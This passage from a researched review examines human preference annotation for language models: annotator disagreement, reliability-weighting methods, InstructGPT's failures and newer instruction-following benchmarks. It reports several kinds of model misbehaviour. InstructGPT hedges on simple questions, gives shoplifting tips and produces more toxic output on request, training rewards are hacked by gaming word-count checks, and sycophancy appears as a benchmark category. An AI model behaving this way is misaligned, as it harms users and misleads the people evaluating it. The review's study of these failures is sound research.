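The effect is visible in their scores for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response acknowledged the limits of a chatbot. The third psychiatrist gave a high score only if the response explicitly said it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, and 92% of responses got a 2. The first psychiatrist required only that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The third gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the first had given a 4.

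Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which the researchers interpret as structured disagreement. Psychiatrists who use different parts of a scale can produce a negative alpha without ranking responses in opposite orders. When comparing two responses, the third psychiatrist would usually have seen a tie on boundaries. Part of the poor reliability is therefore a difference in strictness, which matters a great deal for a safety threshold but less for a choice between two outputs.

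Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible clinical view. A rubric could settle the question about boundaries by stating whether a response must say that it comes from an AI. The psychiatrists' ratings would then agree more, but only because whoever wrote the rubric had decided for them. Averaging the ratings is also a decision, since it turns a 2 and a 4 into a 3 that matches neither view.

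The study had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, and none rated the same response twice. It shows that experts can disagree in this way, but not how often they do or how stable each one's judgements are.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

If disagreement comes mostly from unreliable annotators, training should trust them less. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, called RGPO, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. It assumes that each pair of responses has one true but unobserved label: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie.

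The method uses its current estimates of annotators' reliability to infer the probable true label for each pair, then uses those labels to re-estimate how often each annotator is right. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. It then discards the pairs inferred to be ties and trains the policy on the rest with direct preference optimisation or a similar method. Pairs on which reliable annotators agree get more weight.

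The formula for the weight starts from s, which is 1 minus the entropy of the vote. Entropy is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The weight is then:

weight = ½ (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

The coefficient λ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With λ at 1 and five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51, so a pair with a 3–2 vote still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

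When Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation, RGPO raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Simply removing the pairs that annotators were least confident about gave 45.2%. Most other results improved too, but a similar model, Qwen2.5 7B, fell from 78.2% to 77.1% on Arena-Hard. Language models judged the responses on these benchmarks, so the gains may not match what people would prefer.

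The method is expensive because it needs several labels for each pair, and it discards more data. The share of pairs treated as ties rose from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. The method also works best if developers know who gave each label. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so the researchers grouped scores by their position in the list, as if one person had given every first score, another every second score, and so on.

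A deeper problem is that the method assumes a single true label. If 70% of annotators like thorough answers and 30% like brief ones, it will usually infer that the thorough answer is better and classify the minority as unreliable, however carefully they worked. Huang and colleagues describe the true label as a statistical device, not an objectively correct answer, but the minority still loses influence.

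### Keeping some disagreement in the data

Developers could instead train only on comparisons with high agreement, but a reward model may learn little from these beyond how to spot obvious faults. Gooding and Mansoor tested this with summaries from the 2020 study. They trained a reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one chosen to cover a range of agreement levels, and one chosen at random.

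The model trained on examples with a range of agreement levels predicted annotators' choices best, and the one trained on examples with the lowest agreement did worst. The poor result is unsurprising, since the label for an 11–11 split is nearly random.

The researchers also compared each model's scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

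| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The set with a range of agreement gave the best results for coherence and relevance, but did far worse than the high-agreement set on factual consistency. A developer worried about hallucinations might reasonably prefer the high-agreement data. However, the random set had a similar mix of agreement to the set with a deliberate range, and its correlation for factual consistency was twice as high. Some of the differences in the table may therefore be due to chance or to the particular summaries in each set.

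Policies trained with the range-of-agreement model also got the highest ROUGE scores. This is weak support, because ROUGE had been poor at predicting which of two good summaries people would choose. It is safer to conclude that comparisons on which annotators split almost evenly make bad training data when used alone, and that there is little reason to remove every comparison with some disagreement.

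### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward model can also learn how much people disagree. Zhang and colleagues propose one that predicts a mean and a variance for each response, assuming that different annotators' scores follow a bell curve. The difference between two responses' scores then also follows a bell curve. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference.

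Suppose response A scores 1 point higher than response B on average. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of annotators will prefer A, 16% will see a tie and almost nobody will prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 60% will prefer A and 23% will prefer B. An ordinary reward model that learned only the 1-point gap could not distinguish these cases.

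This model predicted preferences about as accurately as ordinary models, with roughly 66% accuracy on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. Its AUROC for finding divided pairs was 0.62 on MultiPref, compared with 0.46 for an ordinary model trained on majority labels. Another version, which predicted the probability of each score from 1 to 5, had an AUROC of 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Both versions find divided pairs better than guessing would, but they would still misclassify many pairs.

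Training such a model requires several judgements per pair, but the finished model can estimate disagreement on new pairs without further annotation. Training the policy still requires a single number to maximise, so developers must decide how to handle the spread of judgements. They could lower the reward for divisive responses, which favours bland ones, or leave out divisive prompts. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on these rewards, leaving that to future work.

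### Whose preferences does the model learn?

All these methods use the preferences of whoever did the annotating. Of the 21 annotators from the 2020 summarisation project who answered a survey, 62% were women, 43% were white and 24% were Southeast Asian. About 85% had at least an undergraduate degree, and none was 60 or older. Of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a similar survey, half were men, 53% were Southeast Asian and 32% were white. With so few replies, one person changes a percentage by about 5 points, and annotators who did not reply may differ from those who did.

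Ouyang and colleagues noted that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of its annotators and also those of the researchers who wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and for most of the project the company chose these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Customers' aims may also differ from those of the people who use their products. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to maximise the time people spend on its platform.

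They also suggested that if a text mainly affects a minority group, the judgements of that group's members might deserve more weight than an average gives them. But they usually had only one judgement per comparison, so they could seldom see where annotators disagreed.

InstructGPT did about as well with annotators who had produced no training data as with those who had, which is good evidence that the improvement did not depend on the original team's particular preferences. But the new annotators were hired through the same companies, and InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 that most people would probably have noticed.

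The reward models had to make finer distinctions, and their accuracy fell from 72.4% on annotators whose judgements they were trained on to 69.6% on other annotators. The small drop suggests that people doing this work had a lot in common. It is weak evidence about readers who would never take such a job, or about questions on which countries or religions differ.

### Can one model serve people who disagree?

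In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that combining judgements into a single reward erases legitimate answers. Their example is the year Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. If most annotators choose 1957, training treats 1963 as the worse answer, even though it makes sense to many people in Sabah and Sarawak.

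The researchers had 20 Malaysians judge responses to 107 prompts on local topics. Each prompt had three responses, and three people judged them, accepting as many as they liked. For 79% of prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people. Choosing a single winner would have discarded the other accepted responses.

Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more with majority support, close to the 79% observed. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but the 79% does not show that cultural differences were the reason. People can also accept two answers and still prefer one. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for the cultural explanation, since some defended a losing response on coherent local or practical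 grounds.

Reinforcement learning can turn a narrow majority among annotators into near-certainty in the model's output, even though the reward model still gives the losing response a score. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer one answer and 45% another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the majority's answer gets a reward that is higher by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With the KL coefficient β at 0.05, as in the 2020 summariser, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.20/0.05), or about 55. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the new one would give the majority's answer 98% of the time. Actual training stops short of this optimum but moves the model towards it.

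A deployed model still has to respond when annotators disagree, and Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to align a system with everyone's preferences at once. Sometimes an answer can accommodate both sides, as when a reply about Malaysia gives both dates and explains them. If a request is unclear, the model can ask what the user meant. Neither approach works for disputes about whether to refuse or how long an answer should be, since an answer cannot be both 53 and 356 words long. Developers need a rule for these disputes, and annotators' votes can inform that rule but do not make it fair.

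Ouyang and colleagues suggested separate models for different groups, or one model that can adapt to each group. They warned that someone would still have to choose the groups, and that a group's model could affect people outside it. Ghafouri and colleagues saw no point in adapting a model to preferences that change from one day to the next.

Separate reward models would also each have less training data. Dividing the 2020 study's comparisons among eight groups would leave about 8,000 for each. If accuracy changed with the amount of data at the rate that study found, each group's model would lose a little over 3 points of accuracy. InstructGPT's reward models lost about as much when they predicted the choices of annotators whose data they had not been trained on. For ordinary requests, separate models may therefore improve accuracy little unless the groups differ more than those annotators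 did. Sharing most of a model between groups would reduce the loss from having less data.

The case for separate standards is stronger where people differ as sharply as the psychiatrists did. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a tool built for a crisis hotline could give more weight to experts whose approach suits that setting. They do not think this would work for a general-purpose chatbot, whose next user might be casually looking for ways to cope or might be in immediate danger.

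## Which failures do annotators find in instruction-following models?

InstructGPT's annotators filled in a form about each output before ranking the outputs. Ouyang and colleagues used these forms to count some failures in GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and noticed others while using InstructGPT themselves.

### What annotators recorded

The form had a rating for overall quality from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-or-no marks, although the set changed during the project.

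| Mark | What it catches | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to follow the correct instruction or task | An output that does something other than what the user wanted | Less often |
| Satisfies the constraint in the instruction | Whether an output keeps to an explicit limit, such as two paragraphs or fewer | More often |
| Hallucination | Information missing from the text that the user supplied | Less often |
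| Inappropriate for a customer assistant | Content or language that a business would not want from its assistant | Less often |
| Sexual content; violent content; encouraging or failing to discourage violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm; denigrating a protected class; harmful advice | Particular harms that are visible in the text | Too rare to compare |
| Expresses an opinion; expresses a moral judgement | Outputs that take a side | Too rare to compare |

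Separate marks are useful because an output can succeed in one respect and fail in another. One annotator-written prompt asks for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 wrote only the next step of the recipe, baking the dish, and so failed the task. InstructGPT also began with the baking step but then listed the ingredients, with amounts that are not in the recipe, such as eight zucchini and a pound of ground beef. It had attempted the right task, but an annotator applying the form strictly should have marked a hallucination.

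Another prompt contains a news passage about unemployment and an instruction to give one positive and one negative trend, with rules for hyphens, capitals and full stops. GPT-3 continued the article and quoted an economist who does not appear in the passage. InstructGPT followed the formatting rules, but its positive trend was that recent job gains had been greater than in earlier months, whereas the passage describes a slowdown. The annotator's demonstration also misstated a figure, giving 866,000 as 860,000.

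Annotators marked hallucinations only on closed-domain tasks, where the output should use only information from the prompt. Summarisation is one such task, and the next section covers hallucination in summaries. Annotators can check these outputs against the prompt without research. But only 11.8% of test prompts were closed-domain, and the hallucination rate leaves out facts invented in response to the rest, such as a made-up date in an answer to a history question.

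The rarest marks could not distinguish the models. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's post announcing the results, reported that sexual or violent content, denigration and encouragement of abuse were equally uncommon in both. Differences in rare faults take far more data to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 41% to 21%, researchers need about 80 outputs from each model. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 from each, and the test set had only 3,196 prompts.

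The low rates also depend on what customers asked for. Only 3.9% of test prompts requested advice, so annotators had few chances to find harmful advice. A model could have a low rate of harmful advice and still answer dangerous questions whenever someone asked them.

### What changed between GPT-3 and InstructGPT

The charts in OpenAI's post give exact rates for two of the marks, averaged over models of different sizes.

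| | GPT-3 | Model trained only on demonstrations | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination on closed-domain tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

Ouyang and colleagues give InstructGPT's hallucination rate as 21%, not 17%. The two figures may come from different variants of the model, but OpenAI did not explain the difference. By either figure, InstructGPT invented information at most about half as often as GPT-3.

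The hallucination rates in the middle column complicate the first section's case against imitation. The model trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than half as often as InstructGPT, which was also trained on comparisons in a second stage. Yet annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to those of the largest demonstration-trained model 73% of the time.

Length may be part of the reason. Half of the demonstrations for annotator-written prompts were no longer than 18 tokens, and answers that short leave a model that imitates them little room for invented details. In a separate toxicity test, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the demonstration-trained model wrote very short or broken responses. Annotators also had to put helpfulness first when they compared outputs for training, so they may have chosen a fuller answer even if it contained an unsupported detail. The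 researchers did not test either explanation.

The paper shows results for task failures and explicit constraints in bar charts without printed values. InstructGPT attempted the correct task and followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3. In the conference version by Ouyang and colleagues, the scale of the constraints chart has marks every 10 points and none above 50%, so even the best model probably satisfied explicit constraints in at most a little more than half of cases. Such constraints were not rare, appearing in about a quarter of the reward model's training prompts.

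Annotators' overall preferences agreed with the marks. They preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Two of the researchers had competed to find a good set of examples, each spending an hour experimenting with GPT-3. They used the set that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model.

The test prompts may also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier versions of it. The team repeated the comparison on prompts written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly.

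Public test collections would have suggested that different failures mattered. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers thought this was partly because such collections favour tasks with easily checked answers, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

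### Failures the researchers noticed themselves

Ouyang and colleagues found the remaining failures mainly by using the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. They picked prompts to illustrate each failure, so the examples show that it happened but not how often. Annotators had counted broken constraints but had not measured how performance changed as more constraints were added. For harmful instructions, the team had automatic toxicity scores as well as examples.

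#### Accepting a false premise

InstructGPT accepted the false premise of a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Its response was that there was no clear answer but there were many theories, including that eating a sock helps the brain leave its altered state. The response included a caveat that no hard scientific evidence supported these theories, but none about whether people need to eat socks at all. GPT-3 also accepted the premise and generated a dialogue about socks that taste of enlightenment.

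The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few prompts with false premises for the model to learn how to handle them. In their instructions for the final evaluations, they told annotators that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, an output should correct the premise instead of answering "It's not totally clear". But annotators can apply this rule only to prompts that contain a false premise. Without such prompts, the reward model is never trained on comparisons between answers that accept a false premise and answers that correct it.

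Ouyang and colleagues thought adversarial data collection could greatly reduce both this failure and hedging. In this method, people look for inputs that make a model fail and add them to its training data.

#### Hedging on a simple question

InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. Its answer was that nobody could accurately predict the result. The answer listed the unknown factors, including the cannonball's weight and the distance, and several possible outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers thought the pumpkin would most likely explode.

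They suspected that their instruction to reward "epistemic humility", mentioned in the second section, was part of the cause. An annotator who follows it may prefer a cautious answer even to a simple question. If this happens often, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to outputs with phrases such as "there are many factors", even when the question has a clear answer. Reinforcement learning then makes those phrases more common across the model's outputs. This preference for caution could also have contributed to the answer about socks, which says the matter is unclear instead of correcting the question's false premise.

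The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not report testing it by training a model without the instruction. Their results on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, do not clearly support the explanation. Subtracting the share of answers that are both true and informative from the share that are true gives the share that are true but uninformative, such as "I have no comment".

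| Largest model | True but uninformative | The same, when told to answer only if certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3% | 20% |
| Trained only on demonstrations | 24% | 65% |
| PPO without the pretraining term | under 1% | 36% |
| InstructGPT | 2% | 30% |

The model trained only on demonstrations avoided answering far more often than either model trained on comparisons, the opposite of what one would expect if rewarding humility in comparisons had made the model generally evasive. However, these questions call for short answers, and a long reply that mixes caveats with real possibilities, like the one about the pumpkin, may still count as informative. The figures also come from automatic judges, which the researchers acknowledged had overstated the PPO models' gains.

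The annotators' instructions for the final evaluation included a rule against long or rambling answers, so annotators had reasons both to reward the pumpkin answer and to mark it down. The outcome depended on which reason they considered more important. A later section covers the opposite problem, annotators' preference for confident answers.

#### Losing track of several constraints

InstructGPT did worse when an instruction combined several explicit constraints, as in a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also had trouble with single constraints that are difficult for language models, such as writing a summary in a given number of sentences.

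Probability explains some of this. If a model satisfies each constraint 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it satisfies three constraints together 73% of the time and five together 59%. The film request has twenty conditions, two for each of the ten films. Again assuming independent errors, a model that meets each condition 95% of the time would produce a fully correct list only 36% of the time.

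Annotators may find such errors hard to spot. Counting the sentences in a summary is easy, but checking a list of old films set in France requires looking up every one. Ouyang and colleagues suggested causes for the failures with false premises and hedging, but not for this one.

#### Answering in English

When asked in Swedish for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English, keeping the Swedish word for frog, "groda". It answered a similar French request in French, but that prompt explicitly asked for a story in French. GPT-3 replied to both requests in the right language, but with more ideas for writing exercises instead of a story.

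An automatic classifier identified about 96% of InstructGPT's training data as English, and the team thought the true share might be at least 99%. The Swedish example suggests that the model's instruction-following carried over between languages, but that the model had also learned that good answers are usually in English. The researchers did not count how often this happened. Since annotators generally skipped items in languages they did not know, the reward model would have learned little from the comparisons about which language to prefer.

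#### Complying with harmful requests

In one example, InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3 but was also more harmful. When the researchers asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT offered practical tips. GPT-3 listed other questions, including how to get away with murder, instead of answering.

The team measured the same effect with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for a model to complete. An automatic tool scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1. The table gives average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models.

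| Instruction before the sentence | GPT-3 | Trained only on demonstrations | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Be maximally biased and offensive | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, and about as toxic when given no such instruction. Annotators' ratings confirmed both results. When told to be offensive, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. So the training mainly made the model better at following instructions, and the toxicity of its outputs depended on who was giving them.

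The training instructions had encouraged this obedience by putting helpfulness first. OpenAI acknowledged in its post that models would have to refuse some instructions, and that getting them to do so reliably was still an open problem.

### Single instructions after InstructGPT

Treating an instruction as text to continue, the failure that most clearly separated GPT-3 from InstructGPT, is no longer a major problem in leading models. *MultiChallenge* (2025) describes frontier models as good at following instructions in single-turn conversations (one request and one reply). Older tests can no longer separate the best models. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports that frontier models now score above 9 out of 10 on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 two-turn questions.

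Newer tests therefore use harder requests. InstructGPT used the same form to judge outputs for every prompt, whereas some newer tests use a program to check each constraint and others use a rubric, which here means a list of criteria that people write for a particular prompt.

| Test | What it covers | Prompts | Basis for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (2023) | 25 types of checkable constraint, such as word counts and required keywords | 541 | Programs |
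| IFBench (2025) | 58 new constraints, including counting, copying and manipulating words or characters | 294 | Programs |
| MultiChallenge (2025) | Four kinds of difficulty in longer conversations | 273 | Human-written rubrics |
| AdvancedIF (2025) | Complex requests, instructions from earlier turns and system prompts | 1,645 | Human-written rubrics |

The sizes of the first two tests come from *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), and those of the other two from *AdvancedIF* (2025).

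Models still have trouble following constraints, and a good score can be misleading. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, found that most models overfit to a small set of constraints, doing well on familiar types but struggling with new ones. For example, a model that reliably writes exactly 200 words may not follow other limits. IFBench remained difficult even after the researchers trained models specifically to follow constraints.

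Programs can check these constraints, so developers can use the results as verifiable rewards without annotators. But a program that only counts words will give full marks to nonsense of the right length. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares ordinary training on such rewards with a corrected method called CALIF. In 1,500 paired comparisons on IFBench, CALIF's responses won 1,065, lost 222 and tied 213. This suggests that ordinary training on automatic checks leaves a lot of room for improvement, at least for small models like those in the study, which had at most 8 billion parameters.

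IFBench also covers less than InstructGPT's annotators did. The IFBench paper acknowledges that its constraints can seem contrived and that many constraints in real requests have no easily checked answer. For example, a program can count the words in a message, but someone has to judge whether the message sounds relaxed.

*AdvancedIF* covers requests of this kind with prompts and rubrics written by experts. Two common measures of the results are the overall pass rate, which is the share of responses that meet every criterion, and the micro pass rate, which is the share of all criteria met. Suppose ten responses have five criteria each and together meet 45 of the 50. The micro pass rate is 90%, but the overall pass rate could be anywhere from 50%, if the five errors are in different responses, to 90%, if they are all in one. The overall rate is more useful for a user who needs every part of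 a request done.

These rubrics also change what people contribute. InstructGPT's annotators read every output they marked, but once experts have written a rubric, developers can apply it to new models automatically. The score then depends on how reliably the automatic judge interprets both the rubric and the response.

### Failures in long conversations

Some failures of current models could hardly have appeared in InstructGPT's results. Its models could handle only about 2,000 tokens, and the team removed prompts longer than 1,000 tokens. About 8% of the reward model's prompts were chats, but annotators judged only the next reply and did not continue the conversation.

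*MultiChallenge* tests models in conversations with more than one turn. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on conversations with language models, lists four scenarios in the benchmark: retaining instructions over a long conversation, recalling information without being explicitly asked to, revising work repeatedly, and answering consistently without sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy).

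Suppose the young man planning his beach date first tells a chatbot to keep every answer under 50 words and mentions that they will cycle there. Several messages later, he asks what to pack. A good reply is still under 50 words, which tests retention, and leaves out a large cool box he could not carry on a bicycle, which tests recall. An annotator who saw only the last message could think a reply was excellent even if it failed both tests.

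*MultiChallenge* found that frontier models had a limited ability to retain instructions across turns, despite their good results on single requests. *Hy-MultiTurn* cites two other tests with similar results. On Multi-IF, a 2024 test in eight languages, the best model's score fell from 87.7% to 70.7% over three turns. A simulation found an average drop of 39% and four recurring kinds of failure.

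The score may fall because of the old problem of accumulating constraints, rather than because the model forgets earlier instructions. If the third reply passes only when it satisfies the instructions from all three turns, and each turn's instructions have an independent 87.7% chance of success, the expected score is 67%, slightly below the 70.7% observed. Accumulating constraints could then explain the whole fall. To isolate forgetting, researchers would have to give a model the same instructions in one message and compare the results.

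More recent models still had the problem. *Hy-MultiTurn* reports that GPT-5 had the best result on EvolIF, a 2026 test that makes conversations progressively harder, with a stability score of 66.4%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so this figure does not measure the best systems available in October 2026.

System prompts create a related difficulty. A system prompt contains instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts, and it applies to everything the user then types. InstructGPT's customers put similar instructions in ordinary prompts. One illustrative prompt describes Marv, a chatbot that answers questions reluctantly and sarcastically, then gives a few lines of conversation for the model to continue. Annotators could see the whole instruction and the reply together.

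In a deployed product, the model has to follow the developer's system prompt for many turns, perhaps while a user who has never seen the prompt asks for something that conflicts with it. The developer may never see the conversation. *AdvancedIF* makes following system prompts one of its three categories. Of the tests it compares, it is the only one that has long conversations, system prompts, and prompts and rubrics written entirely by humans.

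### What the newer tests leave out

None of the four tests in the table has a category for questions with a false premise, one of the failures that Ouyang and colleagues noticed. The closest is the sycophancy part of *MultiChallenge*, but resisting a user's mistaken view during a conversation is different from noticing an error in the first question. A model could keep its position under pressure and still accept a false premise, for example by explaining why people eat socks after meditating. Progress in following instructions is therefore weak evidence of progress on false premises. It may even make the problem harder to notice if the wrong answer is well organised and exactly the requested length.

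These tests can also easily miss hedging. A program that checks only length and format would pass an answer about the pumpkin that never commits to an outcome. A rubric would catch this only if it included a criterion for answering directly. InstructGPT's annotators could lower the overall quality rating for any fault they noticed, even one nobody had anticipated.

Developers have paid more attention to languages other than English since InstructGPT. Multi-IF covers eight languages, and under NVIDIA's 2025 guidelines, annotators marked down responses in the wrong language. Neither reports how often models reply in English to a request in another language, as in the Swedish example. A combined score could also hide this error, because a model might lose points for breaking a constraint while replying in the right language.

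Failures on harmful requests have changed the most. InstructGPT usually complied, whereas later models often refuse, so annotators now must also judge refusals. Refusals were one cause of disagreement in MultiPref, as the previous section showed, so teaching models to refuse did not settle what annotators wanted them to say. For example, a model that refuses to answer a question that assumes Latinos are privileged avoids offensive content but may leave the premise uncorrected.

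## Which failures do annotators find in summaries?

A summary is easier to check than most answers to instructions, because the source should support everything in it. Annotators can look for unsupported statements and for important points that the summary leaves out. The task researchers set strongly affects how many of these faults they find.

### Copied sentences in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers for Reddit posts and for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For 1,024 texts of each kind, annotators chose between the human-written reference and a summary from the model trained on 60,000 comparisons. The majority preferred the model's summary for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

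The researchers found this more worrying than encouraging, because the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. A second model, which had learned to imitate reference summaries before training on comparisons, did so only 6% of the time for Reddit posts and 30% for news.

The researchers also checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves and counted how many made only statements the source supported. The table gives those counts and how often annotators preferred the copying model to each of the others.

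| Model | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news | Copying model preferred, Reddit | Copying model preferred, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on comparisons only (the copying model) | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 | | |
| Trained by imitation, then on comparisons | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 80% | 74% |
| Trained by imitation only | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-2 without further training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 96% | 91% |

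The models may have learned to copy because copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told annotators to penalise false statements but did not mention copying. When untuned GPT-2 happened to copy a sentence, the result was accurate, so training reinforced the habit. Rewording is riskier, and the models that paraphrased often swapped people's names or joined parts of different sentences into a claim that the source did not make.

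The other explanation is that copied text is quick to check. An annotator who recognises a sentence from the post can accept it at once, but has to think about a paraphrase. Ziegler and colleagues considered this explanation because accuracy alone did not seem to explain why annotators preferred copied text to human-written summaries. Annotators even preferred the first three sentences of the source to the reference summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles.

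The 2020 study helps separate the two explanations because Stiennon and colleagues supervised their annotators much more closely. Those annotators rated simple copied summaries of Reddit posts poorly, but on news they still preferred the articles' opening sentences to the reference summaries. Shortcuts or missing instructions therefore probably explain much of the 2019 result for Reddit but less of it for news. The comparison is imperfect because the 2020 team had also removed Reddit references shorter than 24 tokens, which tended to be worse.

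The copying model varied what it copied. Its summaries began with the first three words of the Reddit post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "so". Untuned GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so this is only weak evidence that the comparisons taught the model to recognise important sentences.

### Four ratings for each summary

The 7-point ratings that Stiennon and colleagues collected covered four qualities, with a written description of three points on each scale.

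| Quality | 1 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: how much of the important information is there? | Nothing relevant to the post | At least one important piece of information is missing | Everything needed to understand the situation |
| Accuracy: do the facts match the post? | Completely wrong or invented | At least one substantial claim is unsupported or contradicts the post | No false statements or misleading implications |
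| Coherence: is it easy to understand by itself? | Impossible to understand | Mistakes or confusing phrases make it a bit hard to follow | Perfectly clear |
| Overall quality: how well does it represent the post? | Terrible | Acceptable, but could be much better | Excellent |

The ratings help explain why annotators preferred summaries from models trained on feedback. These models scored higher than the imitation-trained ones on all four qualities, with the biggest gain in coverage. All the models wrote coherent summaries, so coherence had little room to improve. Coverage was also closely related to overall quality across the models. Part of the gain came from longer summaries, and the next section explains how the researchers adjusted for length.

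Annotators gave even the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model a perfect 7 for overall quality on fewer than half of its summaries, so they saw some fault in most of them.

Two summaries the researchers drew at random from this model's output show how serious such faults could be. In the post, a vet's assistant complains that the usual flea treatments have stopped working, except for a product called Comfortis, which the writer worries might harm the dogs. One summary lists Comfortis among the products that fleas are becoming resistant to. The other begins with the claim that nothing has worked. Both contradict the central fact of the post, so neither should get more than a 4 for accuracy. Both are fluent and end with a sensible question, and a reader who had not seen the post would have no reason to doubt them.

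Annotators sometimes had to choose between accuracy and coverage, as with the post about shopping for a wedding dress. The writer, whose mother left when she was 14, fears that she will cry while trying on dresses and offend her future mother-in-law. She also has trouble getting her bridal party together. Summary A mentions both the dresses and the bridal party but wrongly says she doubts whether to try on dresses at all. Summary B says only that she thinks she will turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers considered B entirely accurate, but it leaves out almost everything else in the post, and four of the seven annotators chose A.

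### News articles and their weak references

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their Reddit-trained models on news articles without further training. They told annotators to pay less attention to how smoothly the sentences flowed, because the reference summaries were originally bullet points. The table gives average ratings for overall quality. T5 is a language model that other researchers had trained on news summaries.

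| Summaries | Average length in characters | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, trained on news references | 316 | 5.92 |
| News references | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate news references | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on feedback about Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7-billion-parameter pretrained model, with example summaries in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
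| 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate Reddit references | 127 | 4.41 |

The feedback model scored 0.84 points more than the model that had imitated Reddit summaries, and only 0.15 less than the one trained on news, although its summaries were little more than half as long. Training on comparisons of Reddit summaries therefore helped it summarise a very different kind of text. The model that had imitated Reddit summaries scored slightly lower than the pretrained one, so imitation did not help with news.

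The result in the first row is awkward for the field, because a program can copy an article's first three sentences without any machine learning. Length accounts for much of the advantage. The researchers estimated that the opening sentences would score 5.68 if they were as short as the references, reducing their advantage over the references from 0.69 points to 0.14.

The references also had real faults. They came from the "highlights" that news sites printed with each article, whose writers could assume that readers had seen the headline. The dataset does not include the headlines, so a highlight that leaves out the main point because the headline gave it looks like a bad summary. Some references also included facts that were not in the article. Excluding the 20 articles on which references lost most heavily raises their relative score by about half a point, but this exaggerates the effect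 of these faults, because excluding the worst results is bound to raise the score. The references won by a similar margin on seven other articles.

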